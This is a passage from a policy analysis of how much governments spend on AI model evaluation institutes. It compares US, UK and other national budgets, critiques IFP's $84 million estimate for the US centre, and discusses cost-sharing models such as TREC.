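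This evidence is limited because a list of the people who joined leaves out those who turned down an offer or left soon afterwards. It also doesn't show how much the mission, rather than pay, attracted them, since the institute may pay some specialists more than an ordinary civil servant. Still, the team has more than 100 people, which is too many to dismiss as a few unusually public-spirited exceptions.

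CAISSI makes a similar offer. NIST describes it as a startup within government, with offices in Washington and San Francisco, and it tests leading models before their release. But it attaches conditions that make the offer less attractive:

- Staff must be US citizens and work in person, which excludes many otherwise suitable candidates.
- A new employee may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies that keeping the person is in the public interest.
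- For the frontier assessment job, applicants needed at least a year of specialised experience, and could not use a degree in its place.

The centre also stopped publishing its research in 2026. Researchers often accept lower pay in return for being able to publish, and published work helps them get their next job. Classified or confidential results help their careers less, even though such results may matter more to the government.

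Access to unreleased models is also an unreliable way to attract and keep staff, because it depends on voluntary agreements. If a developer ended its agreement, staff who had joined to study its models would have less reason to stay, and the developer might offer them jobs.

Mission and access therefore seem able to attract good people for a few years, if posts are available and the work is stable. They are less likely to keep a senior specialist who receives a much larger offer. A government that relies on mission and access should expect regular departures and have at least two people who understand each important test. Adding a second specialist in each subject area of a six-area programme would cost about $1.5 million a year at $250,000 per FTE.

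## What do governments spend on AI evaluation now?

The UK has the largest published budget for a national AI evaluation institute, £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. The US centre has roughly $10 million, and the President has asked Congress to raise that to $27 million. Canada, Singapore and Australia have each announced funding worth about $5 million to $8 million a year. Japan, South Korea, France and China seem to have published no separate figure.

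### What Congress gave the US centre for 2026

For the 2026 financial year, NIST must spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for expanding the work through CAISI, as the centre was then called. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes these instructions from the joint explanatory statement, in which House and Senate negotiators tell agencies how to divide their money. President Trump signed the law that funds NIST on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the financial year, according to *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026).

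The instructions set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI work and a maximum of $10 million for the centre. NIST could therefore give the centre $6 million and still follow them, as long as it spent at least $49 million on other AI work. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies have to follow the statement and need the committees' approval before they cut a programme listed in it. That gives the minimum for AI some force, but it doesn't guarantee the centre any money. The Associated Press figure of $10 million a year is therefore best read as the most that Congress earmarked for the centre.

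NIST's budget submission for 2027 gives slightly higher figures, with a 2026 appropriation of $56.0 million for all its AI work and an existing base of $11 million for the centre. The $11 million doesn't necessarily break the $10 million limit, because the limit applied to expansion and NIST may pay for some of the centre's older work from the rest of its AI money.

An appropriation also differs from what an agency spends in the year. Congress provided $51.0 million for NIST's AI work in 2025, but NIST committed only $38.2 million of it to salaries, contracts and other costs. NIST expected to commit $70.0 million in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, presumably by using most of the money left over from 2025. Its commitments were therefore expected to rise by 83 per cent between 2025 and 2026, while its appropriation rose by 10 per cent.

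Staff losses may explain part of the shortfall in 2025. By May, NIST had lost about 420 employees, mostly through voluntary departure schemes (Szakal, 2025, *NIST Budget Update*). Slow approvals can also delay spending. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies had 45 days from the signing of the 2026 law to submit their spending plans, which would have made the deadline 9 March. NIST's plan was still under review within the executive branch on 27 March, almost halfway through the financial year (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*).

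### The request for 2027

Published figures for the 2027 request differ by $1 million. IFP gives $27 million for the centre, while a later presentation by Gates and Szakal, from June 2026, shows an increase from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The budget submission matches IFP's figure, adding $16 million to the existing $11 million "for a total effort of $27 million".

The higher figure probably comes from adding the wrong budget lines. NIST's total AI budget would rise by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. Of that increase, $16.053 million would expand the centre and $0.947 million would cover rising costs across all of NIST's AI work. Adding the full increase to the centre's $11 million gives exactly $28.0 million, but some of the $0.947 million belongs to other AI projects.

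The request would put $11 million of the new money into rapid testing of US and foreign systems, and $5 million into research and published evaluations of leading models. NIST says the centre would then publish eight testing reports in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 instead of five. The increase comes to $4 million for each extra report in 2027, but this isn't the cost of an evaluation, because much of the centre's work never appears in a public report. The centre would also have to resume publishing, which it stopped doing in 2026.

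AI is the only NIST programme for which the President requested an increase. The request would cut $145 million from the agency's other research programmes, including $52.9 million from core metrology, $29.5 million from quantum science and $4.5 million from cybersecurity and privacy. Some of these cuts could indirectly affect AI evaluation. For example, testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack draws on the kind of expertise that NIST's cybersecurity staff have.

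For 2026, the President requested $707.2 million for NIST's research programmes, but Congress provided $843.9 million, about 19 per cent more. Congress may be equally generous to the centre in 2027, or it may restore the programmes that the President wants to cut and leave less for AI.

### The House and Senate texts

Neither chamber's published totals show how much the centre would get. The House version provides $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, slightly less than the $729.2 million the President requested, according to Gates and Szakal, who list no separate amount for AI. If the House also wanted to give the centre $27 million, it would have to make cuts elsewhere in NIST about as large as those the President proposed.

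The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its bill on 12 November. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI as one of several research fields, without an amount. The opening pages of the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* do the same. Any instruction about the centre would normally come later in that statement, in the passage on NIST. News coverage of the bill has paid little attention to the centre.

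The House total for NIST, $1.3 billion, is higher than the Senate's, but it includes $274.6 million for local projects chosen by members of Congress. Without those projects, the House figure is $1.03 billion, so the two chambers may be close on funding for NIST's own work.

The Senate text also has little legal weight so far. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) describes itself as a draft for the committee's use in preparing for markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. A separate House bill would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, but would not itself provide any money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a committee had approved the House bill.

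### What is in force in December 2026

No US appropriation for the 2027 financial year is in force. A temporary law that Trump signed on 2 September extended federal funding to 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. By 30 November the House had passed three of the 12 annual spending bills and the Senate had passed none.

This kind of temporary law, called a continuing resolution, keeps agencies funded at existing levels. The centre therefore stays at its 2026 level of $10 million to $11 million a year and can't count on the requested increase to fill the 34 new posts. At $11 million a year, it would get about $2.2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December.

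Another extension is more likely than a full budget. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expects one that lasts until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House budget office is preparing for an extension to 31 March, according to *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026), an article by a law firm. The office has asked Congress for exceptions that would let some programmes spend more in the meantime. The article's examples include missile defence, submarines and NASA's Moon programme, but not AI evaluation.

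If the extension runs to 31 March and Congress then grants the full $27 million, the centre will have about $5.5 million for the first half of the year and $21.5 million for the second. To use it all within the year, it would have to spend almost four times as fast in the second half, while still recruiting the people to do the work. NIST can carry some unspent money into the next year, as it did with $81 million of its research account at the end of 2025, so money that arrives late would not necessarily be lost. But the evaluations it was meant to fund would be delayed, possibly until after the models had been replaced.

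Akin points out that the Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January and could reopen spending levels. If they do, neither of the current texts would be a reliable guide to the outcome.

### Budgets in other countries

The UK's AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year. The money comes from its parent department's budget, so ministers can change the amount without a separate law.

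The European Commission has not published a budget for model evaluations by its AI Office. The clearest figure is for its 2025 tender for outside help with AI safety, worth up to €9.08 million over three years. The contracts cover evaluations of risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The AI Office's own technical staff are an additional cost.

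Canada committed C$50 million over five years when it set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in 2024. Part of the money pays for research by outside academics. Singapore made an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, its safety institute. The government had launched the centre in 2022 with S$50 million, but only part of that sum pays for AI evaluation because the centre also works on subjects such as privacy technology.

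The Australian government committed A$29.9 million to a new AI Safety Institute in its National AI Plan of December 2025. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion over five years, most of it for computing, start-ups and other support for the industry. Safe and Trusted AI, the part of the mission that covers the country's safety institute, got ₹204.6 million, or 0.2 per cent of the budget.

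The Japanese and South Korean institutes are part of larger public bodies, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency and South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. These hosts may pay for offices, administration and some of the staff. France and China have each built a network of existing organisations instead of a single new laboratory. The French network, INESIA, includes the national cybersecurity agency and the public research institute Inria. The China AI Safety and Development Association links universities, state research bodies and other institutes. In both countries, the cost of evaluation is spread across the members' budgets.

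The table gives the amounts that governments announced when they set up these programmes, except for the US and UK figures, which are annual. Later budgets may have changed these amounts. The periods for Singapore and Australia are assumptions based on the usual length of such funding.

| Country | Amount | Period | Per year | What it includes | Legal status | Source |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|---|---|
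| US, centre only | Up to $10m | 2026 financial year | Up to $10m | CAISI, now CAISSI | Maximum set in the statement with an appropriation; a temporary law extends 2026 levels to 11 December | Federal Budget IQ |
| US, all AI work at NIST | $56.0m | 2026 financial year | $56.0m | The centre, other AI research, measurement and standards | Appropriation | NIST |
| US, centre only | $27m | 2027 financial year | $27m | Existing work and 34 new posts | Request | NIST |
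| UK | £66m | Annual | £66m | Testing, research and policy work; access to national computing is separate | Part of a department's budget | AI Security Institute |
| EU | Up to €9.08m | 3 years | €3.0m | Outside contracts only | Maximum value of a tender | European Commission |
| Canada | C$50m | 5 years | C$10m | The institute and outside research | Multi-year commitment | Canadian government |
| Singapore | S$50m | 5 years (assumed) | S$10m | All of the Digital Trust Centre's work | Research funding | Singapore government |
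| Australia | A$29.9m | 4 years (assumed) | A$7.5m | The new institute | Government commitment | Australian government |
| India | ₹204.6m | 5 years | ₹41m | Safe and Trusted AI projects | Programme approved by cabinet | Indian government |
| Japan | No separate figure | – | – | Institute inside a larger agency | – | – |
| South Korea | No separate figure | – | – | Institute inside a larger research body | – | – |
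| France | No separate figure | – | – | Network of existing bodies | – | – |
| China | No separate figure | – | – | Network of existing bodies | – | – |

### Why the totals mislead

Multi-year pledges make small programmes look larger than they are. Canada's C$50 million (about $36 million) is spread over five years, so the annual amount is about 8 per cent of the UK institute's annual budget. Comparing the whole pledge with that budget gives a figure of about 40 per cent.

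Budgets also differ in what they include. The UK figure includes grants and policy work as well as testing. The EU tender leaves out the cost of the officials who decide what to test and what to do about the results. Institutes that borrow staff or offices from a host cost more than their budgets show.

Money for unrelated projects can distort an agency's total. The Senate Appropriations Committee announced that the 2026 law gave NIST $1.25 billion to spur research in fields such as AI and quantum science, compared with $857 million in the research account the year before. But almost a third of that, $405.3 million, was for outside projects chosen by members of Congress, and NIST's own research programmes got $13.3 million less than in 2025.

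Szakal's 2025 presentation announced a plan to invest $10.0 million of NIST's base research funding in AI that year. NIST's later submission shows $51.0 million for AI in 2025, so the $10.0 million was probably an addition to existing work or a part of it. It was not the centre's budget or NIST's total spending on AI.

The US figures leave out more than most because they exclude other agencies' own tests and the specialists those agencies lend to TRAINS. The UK's security agencies do similar work outside the AI Security Institute's budget. Comparing the two institutes' budgets is therefore reasonable, but neither covers all of its country's spending on AI evaluation.

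### Spending as a share of the government's budget

A larger government can more easily afford a given sum, so the next table shows each annual budget as a share of total government spending. The spending totals are rounded and cover only central government, except in the UK, where the total covers the whole public sector.

| Programme | Annual budget | Government spending | Budget per million spent |
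|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US, centre in 2026 | $10m | $7.0tn | $1.40 |
| US, centre as requested for 2027 | $27m | $7.0tn | $3.90 |
| US, all AI work at NIST in 2026 | $56m | $7.0tn | $8 |
| UK | £66m | £1.35tn | £49 |
| Canada | C$10m | C$580bn | C$17 |
| Singapore | S$10m | S$125bn | S$80 |
| Australia | A$7.5m | A$790bn | A$9 |
| India | ₹41m | ₹50tn | ₹0.80 |

As a share of public spending, the UK spends about 34 times as much on its institute as the US does on its centre. The ratio would fall to 13 if the US centre got the full $27 million. It would fall to six if all of NIST's AI work were counted, but that would overstate US spending because much of that work isn't evaluation. Even if half of the UK budget went on grants and policy work, differences in accounting couldn't explain the gap unless other US agencies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on evaluations that their published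 budgets don't identify.

Singapore devotes a larger share of its public spending to AI evaluation than the UK does, although the UK's share would be larger if AI evaluation accounted for less than about 60 per cent of the Digital Trust Centre's work. The share of public spending is a guide to how much priority a government gives the work. Because testing a model costs about the same in Singapore as in London, the absolute amount is a better guide to how much work a government can do, and Singapore's budget is less than a tenth of the UK's.

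### Would the UK's share really equal $850 million in the US?

IFP claims that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that the UK devotes to its institute. With current figures, the answer is about $340 million:

£66 million ÷ £1.35 trillion × $7.0 trillion = $342 million

Using slightly higher totals for both countries, £1.4 trillion and $7.4 trillion, gives $349 million, so the choice of year does not change the result much.

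The figure depends more on what the UK budget is compared with. UK public spending includes schools, policing and other services that US states and cities largely pay for, so the US side should arguably include state and local spending too. Other comparisons, such as with the size of the economy, also give higher figures.

| Basis of comparison | Calculation | US equivalent |
|---|---|---:|
| UK public spending and US federal spending | £66m ÷ £1.35tn × $7.0tn | $342m |
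| Population | $88m ÷ 69m people × 340m people | $434m |
| Public spending at all levels in both countries | £66m ÷ £1.35tn × $11tn | $538m |
| Size of the economy | £66m ÷ £3.0tn × $30tn | $660m |

None of these comes close to $850 million. Scaling up the UK institute's budget by the ratio of US federal spending to total UK spending would give that figure only if the institute's budget were about £164 million a year, two and a half times its actual size, or if total UK spending were about £540 billion, far below the actual amount.

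One possible explanation is based on that second number. UK departments' budgets for day-to-day services, which exclude most welfare payments, state pensions and debt interest, total a little over £500 billion. Dividing £66 million by that total and multiplying by all US federal spending would give about $850 million. This comparison would be unfair because the US total includes pensions, health insurance and debt interest.

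A different set of inputs produces almost the same answer. In 2023 the UK government gave the taskforce that became the institute an initial £100 million. Dividing that by £1.3 trillion in UK public spending and applying the same share to $11 trillion of spending by all levels of US government gives $846 million, though this treats a start-up sum as an annual budget. Because both calculations give roughly $850 million, the arithmetic alone can't show which inputs IFP used, or whether it used others.

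The $850 million figure therefore overstates what the UK's commitment would equal in the US. About $350 million is the better estimate for federal spending, and $660 million is the most that any of the usual comparisons supports. Even $350 million is about 13 times what the President requested for the centre in 2027 and six times the 2026 appropriation for all of NIST's AI work.

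## How much would an adequate programme cost?

Published estimates for a fully staffed US centre range from $67 million to $155 million a year. IFP puts the figure at $84 million and explains enough of its method for others to test it. A programme of 30 people with a narrower remit would cost about $14 million to $17 million a year. Each figure is based on a list of tasks, so the cost depends on what a government asks its evaluators to do.

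### How IFP reaches $84 million

IFP began with the tasks that CAISI had received from the Commerce Department and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy. The plan's recommendations aren't legally binding. IFP estimated how many people each task needed after speaking to members of leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. By its estimate, a limited centre, the smallest it thought would still be useful, would cost $26 million a year, and an "equipped" centre, able to do every task on the list, $84 million.

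By IFP's count, CAISI had about $15 million in 2026. That is more than Congress provided, because it includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026.

IFP sorts the equipped centre's work into four workstreams. The staff numbers in the table assume IFP's all-in cost of $350,000 per FTE.

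| Workstream | Cost | Implied FTE | What the limited centre would give up |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 | Joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and hackathons |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 | All but basic evaluations and baseline standards |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7m | 39 | Frequent, wide-ranging tests and most work with intelligence agencies |
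| Share findings, shape standards, work with industry | $10.2m | 29 | Most international work and help with protecting companies' AI secrets |
| **Total** | **$52.0m** | **149** | |

These sums leave out the cost of the help IFP expects from other agencies with tests involving weapons of mass destruction. IFP also assigns few people to general capability tests, which it thinks companies already do well.

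IFP then adds support staff, at one for every six to ten technical staff, and a further 10 per cent for overhead. It sets contracts and grants at 10 per cent of the resulting base, and computing at 8 per cent:

total = staff cost × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = staff cost × 1.298

Working backwards from the two totals gives the following budgets.

| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---:|---:|
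| Staff | $20.0m (57 FTE) | $64.7m (185 FTE) |
| Overhead | $2.0m | $6.5m |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2m | $7.1m |
| Computing | $1.8m | $5.7m |
| **Total** | **$26.0m** | **$84.0m** |

This is a reconstruction from the totals and percentages in IFP's text. IFP also publishes a spreadsheet that itemises the costs, and its staff count may differ from this one. The reconstruction implies 36 support staff for 149 others, or about one for every four, which is more than IFP's ratio of one for every six to ten. At IFP's ratio, the total would be $74–79 million. IFP may have applied the ratio separately to two groups, such as leadership and operations. One person in each group for every eight technical staff would bring the total back to $84 million.

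IFP's ratios give a total cost of $454,000 per FTE, including overhead, contracts and computing. NIST's budget request for CAISI is close to that, at about $472,000 for each of its 34 new posts. However, NIST would pay lower salaries and spend almost a third of the money on contracts and other outside services, compared with 8 per cent in IFP's model.

### IFP's reasons and its interest

IFP wants Congress to spend this money. In April 2026 it was one of 26 signatories to a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI but did not specify an amount.

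IFP's main argument is that new models keep catching the government unprepared. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the White House hurriedly set up a taskforce on the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. IFP argues that a permanent team would have told ministers and agencies what to expect.

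That is a good argument for having such a team, but it doesn't show how big the team should be. IFP notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter, which shows only that the US can afford to spend that much. IFP also calls the spending an exceptional return on investment, but doesn't estimate the damage from the attacks or policy mistakes that the centre would prevent.

As an advocate, IFP has an incentive to choose high figures, and it does assume high salaries. But some of its other choices lower the total. For example, it estimates staffing conservatively for tests of backdoors and resistance to attack because people outside government can do much of that work, though it says these open research problems could occupy many more staff.

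### Replacing tests and paying outside experts

IFP expects tests to last "many years". If they last only a year or two, like most recent benchmarks, the contracts budget will need to grow more than the staff budget.

Suppose the equipped centre keeps 20 test suites in service, each like the 200-task agent suite in the earlier worked example. Building each suite takes about 2,200 hours of staff time and $590,000 in payments to outside experts. If a suite lasts five years, the centre has to build four a year and pay experts $2.4 million annually. If a suite lasts only 14 months, the centre has to build 17 a year and pay experts $10.1 million, which is $3 million more than IFP allows for all contracts and grants.

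The staff time would be manageable. Building 17 suites a year takes about 19 FTE, and IFP's figure for developing evaluations and standards implies 70 FTE. IFP hopes staff can move on to other work after the first few years, which these 19 people could not do. Even so, the centre would run out of money for outside experts long before it ran out of engineers.

Trials with human participants could use up the contracts budget even faster. The laboratory trial with 153 novices would have needed about 880 people to produce a reliable result. At the $20 an hour assumed earlier, their wages alone would come to about $2.6 million, more than the limited centre's budget for contracts and grants.

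### Computing at 8 per cent

At today's usual settings and list prices, running the three suites in the earlier example costs about $53,000 per model in computing. The equipped centre's $5.7 million computing budget would therefore cover more than 100 models, while the limited centre could test 33.

UK AISI found that raising the token limit by a factor of 10 to 50 was useful for cyber tests. A tenfold increase on the long agent tasks raises the cost to about $458,000 per model. The equipped centre could then test 12 models a year and the limited centre fewer than four. At 50 times the usual limit, the equipped centre could afford to test two models a year.

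Developers could ease the problem by providing free access to their models. IFP expects the centre to test closed models where it has agreements with their developers, but lists no separate payment for access. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill that would write the centre into law, would keep these agreements voluntary. It would also bar governments from using information a developer supplies to regulate that developer. This would make cooperation less risky for companies, but it wouldn't guarantee free access.

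Costs may also rise quickly. *The Price of Progress* found that running the best model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. If the equipped centre's computing costs tripled every year, its total budget would reach $130 million after two years, including $51 million for computing. If they doubled every year, the total would be $101 million. The lower rate may be more realistic for a fixed set of tasks, since some new models in 2026 have cost less to run than the ones they replaced. Demand for testing could also grow. CNA reported in October that CAISSI has a role in the administration's framework for testing leading models before deployment.

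A fixed percentage of staff costs is a poor way to budget for computing. IFP's formula would give the centre less money for computing if it paid lower salaries, even though developers' prices don't depend on federal pay. A better method is to multiply the number of models by the number of attempts per model and the expected cost per attempt, and to keep a reserve for models that turn out to need larger token limits.

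### Does IFP count overhead twice?

IFP's $350,000 per FTE is already an all-in cost, so the extra 10 per cent ($6.5 million) for "other overhead costs" may cover some of the same things again. IFP calls it a buffer, and a centre that needs classified rooms might use it, since the average NIST employee doesn't work in one. Without a specific purpose like that, there is little reason to include it.

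The $350,000 may already include part of the cost of support staff, because NIST pays many of them from shared overhead. Correcting for this overlap would change the total less than using the $250,000 per FTE that NIST's current salaries imply.

The next table changes one assumption at a time, then combines the changes. Spending on contracts and computing stays at IFP's dollar amounts except in rows that change it.

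| Change | Equipped centre, per year |
|---|---:|
| IFP's estimate | $84m |
| No separate overhead | $78m |
| Staff at $250,000 per FTE | $64m |
| Both of these | $59m |
| Outside experts for 17 new suites a year | $87m |
| Computing after tripling for two years | $130m |
| All of these changes | $108m |

IFP has probably budgeted too much for staff and too little for computing and outside experts. Because these errors partly cancel out, $84 million is a plausible budget for the listed tasks in the first years. If computing costs rise quickly, that amount will soon be too low, even with cheaper staff.

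### Figures from Congress

In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed two very different amounts for the centre. One was in a discussion draft he released with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also let the centre hire "critical technical experts" at salaries above the usual federal limits, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported.

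The draft covered so many subjects that up to eight committees would have had to consider it. Its sponsors therefore split it into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill for the centre would authorise only $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which would pay for 44 people at IFP's ratios.

The bill would require those people to test US and foreign models, run classified evaluations, help NIST's laboratories write standards, compare AI progress in the US and rival countries, and assess security against at least seven kinds of attack. The centre would also have 180 days to define which systems count as "frontier".

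The bill limits expert hires to 15, with pay of up to the Vice President's salary, about $290,000. Including benefits, paying all 15 that much would cost about $1.9 million a year more than paying them the top salary CAISI advertised. The limit would matter much more in a larger centre, because 15 people would be a third of the staff that $20 million supports but only 7 per cent of the staff that $100 million would support. The limit is also loosely drafted and, read literally, applies to every appointment under that part of the bill, including ordinary staff.

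When the House Science Committee considered the bill on 25 June, Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He also proposed removing the cap on expert hires. He withdrew both amendments because he didn't know the right numbers. According to Roll Call, he acknowledged that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher authorisation and promised to work on the figure.

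The committee approved an amended version by 29 votes to 0, according to Modern Action, a website that explains legislation. At a hearing in July, when the bill still authorised $20 million, Obernolte said he believed the centre would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, agreed that it could use more resources but gave no amount, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

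Obernolte's $100 million is therefore better evidence of what the bill's sponsor would support than of what the work costs. The bill as introduced would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study how much funding the centre needs. The Secretary would have to report each year on the centre's budget and staffing gaps, and these reports might eventually support a firmer estimate.

By mid-September none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them into a single bill that could get a vote in December, according to Saxena. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

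An authorisation of $20 million would also be $7 million below the President's request for 2027. Congress can appropriate more than it has authorised, but House rules let opponents object when it does. A low authorisation could therefore make a larger budget slightly harder to pass.

### A centre with its own secure computers

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre, called CAISI+, with its own high-security computing facilities. The centre would cost an estimated $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus a one-off $155 million to $275 million to set up. Spread over five years, the setup cost adds $31 million to $55 million a year, for an annual total of $98 million to $210 million.

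IFP includes no comparable setup cost, which explains much of the difference. A centre might need its own facility if it had to hold the files of unreleased models or run dangerous tests on classified data. It can avoid most of the setup cost if it can test models on the developers' computers or borrow a secure facility from another agency. But a centre that borrows a facility depends on the owner's timetable, which could be a problem if a developer wants to release a model within weeks.

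The table compares the US figures, with staff numbers at IFP's ratios.

| Proposal | Per year | Implied FTE | Status |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| House bill | $20m | 44 | Authorisation; no floor vote by mid-September |
| IFP, limited centre | $26m | 57 | Think-tank estimate |
| President's request for 2027 | $27m | 59 | Budget request |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67m–$155m, plus setup | – | Think-tank estimate |
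| IFP, equipped centre | $84m | 185 | Think-tank estimate |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100m | 220 | Withdrawn |

The President's request is almost the same as IFP's estimate for a limited centre. IFP considers the request too low for the full list of tasks, and notes that officials prepared it before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### How quickly could the US centre use more money?

The US centre probably couldn't spend $84 million well in 2027, even if it eventually needs that much each year. It has an estimated 15 to 40 FTE now, and NIST expects the 34 requested posts to add 25 FTE in their first year. At IFP's ratios, 40 to 65 FTE would use $18 million to $30 million, a range that includes the requested $27 million.

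Reaching 185 FTE would take several years of much faster hiring. If a centre hired 34 people a year and each stayed for four years, its staff would level off at 136. To grow from 40 people to 185 in three years while losing a quarter of its staff annually, it would need to hire roughly 76 a year. The UK institute has built a technical team of more than 100 since 2023, which shows that growth on this scale is possible.

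Congress could increase funding for contracts and computing sooner, because they don't depend on permanent posts. But someone still has to specify the contracts and check the results, so a sudden increase would be most useful for work the existing staff had already designed, such as repeating a promising evaluation with more participants or larger token limits.

### What would a programme of 30 people cost?

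Most countries don't need everything on CAISI's list. A government that wants to test leading models for a few serious risks, contribute to standards and advise its own ministers could start with about 30 people. At $350,000 per FTE and with IFP's percentages, the annual budget would be:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Staff | 30 × $350,000 | $10.50m |
| Overhead | 10% of staff | $1.05m |
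| Contracts and grants | 10% of staff and overhead | $1.16m |
| Computing | 8% of staff and overhead | $0.92m |
| **Total** | | **$13.63m** |

The contracts budget would buy about two agent suites a year from outside experts. The programme could keep four in service if each stayed useful for two years, but only two or three if each lasted 14 months, which is too few to cover several kinds of risk properly. The computing budget would pay for testing 17 models on the three suites in the earlier example, or two if the long tasks needed ten times as many tokens.

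Estimating costs from the work itself gives a different mix of spending. Suppose the same programme builds four agent suites a year and tests ten models, with ten times the usual token limit on long tasks. Outside experts would cost about $2.4 million and computing about $4.6 million. With 30 staff at $350,000 per FTE and no separate overhead, the total is $17.4 million, or $14.4 million at $250,000. IFP's percentages therefore give a reasonable total for a country with lower salaries, but too little for outside experts and computing.

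Rising computing costs would put more strain on a small programme if its total budget stayed fixed. If the $0.92 million computing bill tripled every year, it would reach $8.3 million in two years. The $7.4 million increase would equal the cost of 21 of the 30 staff. To pay for it without cutting posts, the government would have to raise the programme's budget from $13.6 million to $21.0 million. The programme could instead keep its token limits and test fewer models, but it might then underestimate what the newest models can do.

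Few detailed estimates exist of what other countries need, so these figures are also a rough way to judge existing budgets. The $5 million to $8 million a year that Canada, Singapore and Australia have each announced would pay for 11 to 18 people at IFP's costs, or 15 to 25 with staff at $250,000 per FTE. That is enough for one or two specialist teams. An institute of that size could cover a wider range of risks by reusing tests built by others, if it kept enough experts to judge whether those tests were still valid.

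## Who else can pay, and what does that do to independence?

Other organisations can pay for much of a government's AI evaluation work. A government loses little independence by sharing costs with other public bodies. AI developers can save it more money, especially by giving it free access to their models, but they then have some control over what evaluators see and publish.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the public body keeps | What it gives up |
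|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tasks | Public body for the tests, participants for their own runs | Questions and scoring | Any power to make developers take part |
| Joint testing | Each institute for its own staff | A say in the design | Sole choice of models, risks and timing |
| Open-source tools | The institute that writes them, with outside help | Control of the main version | Income from users |
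| Contracts | Public body | Choice of subject, final judgement | Some knowledge of how the test works |
| Joint research | Each partner for its own share | A say in the subject | Sole control of data and publication |
| Loan from a federal fund | Another part of government, until repayment | Control of the work | Part of its future budget |
| Foundation | Donors | Official findings | Some influence over which projects go ahead |
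| Non-profit evaluators | Donors | Its own budget | Choice of what to test |
| Free model access | Developers | Methods and conclusions | Certainty that access will continue |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Developers or donors | Only the powers a law gives it | First-hand knowledge of the model |

### Shared tasks

In a shared task, an organiser gives many teams the same data, each team runs its own system, and the organiser scores the results. NIST's best-known example is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which has tested search software since 1992. It grew out of a request from DARPA for a collection of about a million documents. NIST collected the documents and judged which were relevant to each query. It used the participants' results to choose which documents to judge, so it didn't have to read all of them.

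TREC cost $29.0 million from 1991 to 2009, in 2009 prices, or about $1.5 million a year. The figure comes from *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), a study NIST commissioned from the research institute RTI International. One passage gives $41.7 million, but the study's yearly figures add up to $29.0 million, and Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) put public support at about the same amount.

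NIST paid 39 per cent of the total, DARPA 20 per cent, other government bodies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) 35 per cent, and organisations outside government 6 per cent. Participants paid to run their own search systems, but taxpayers paid nearly all the cost of the tests.

To estimate the benefits, RTI compared the real world with one in which TREC had never existed. Researchers found it hard to work out what they would have spent without TREC, so RTI used contingent valuation, which means asking people directly what something is worth to them. Each respondent saw a sum based on the size of their organisation's research team and said whether TREC had been worth at least that much. The sum then rose or fell until the answer changed. RTI received 404 responses and used the 93 from people at US organisations. It then used research spending to scale up their answers to cover organisations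 that hadn't replied.

Rowe and colleagues discounted costs and benefits by 7 per cent a year, which gives these ratios:

respondents only: $53.3 million ÷ $15.9 million = 3.35

scaled up: $80.7 million ÷ $15.9 million = 5.07

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are uncertain. If the correct cost were $41.7 million and the timing of the spending were the same, the ratios would fall to about 2.4 and 3.6. At most 28 people, all at private companies, accounted for 86 per cent of the reported benefits. People who had found TREC useful were probably more likely to reply, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge. The first amount a respondent sees can also influence their final answer.

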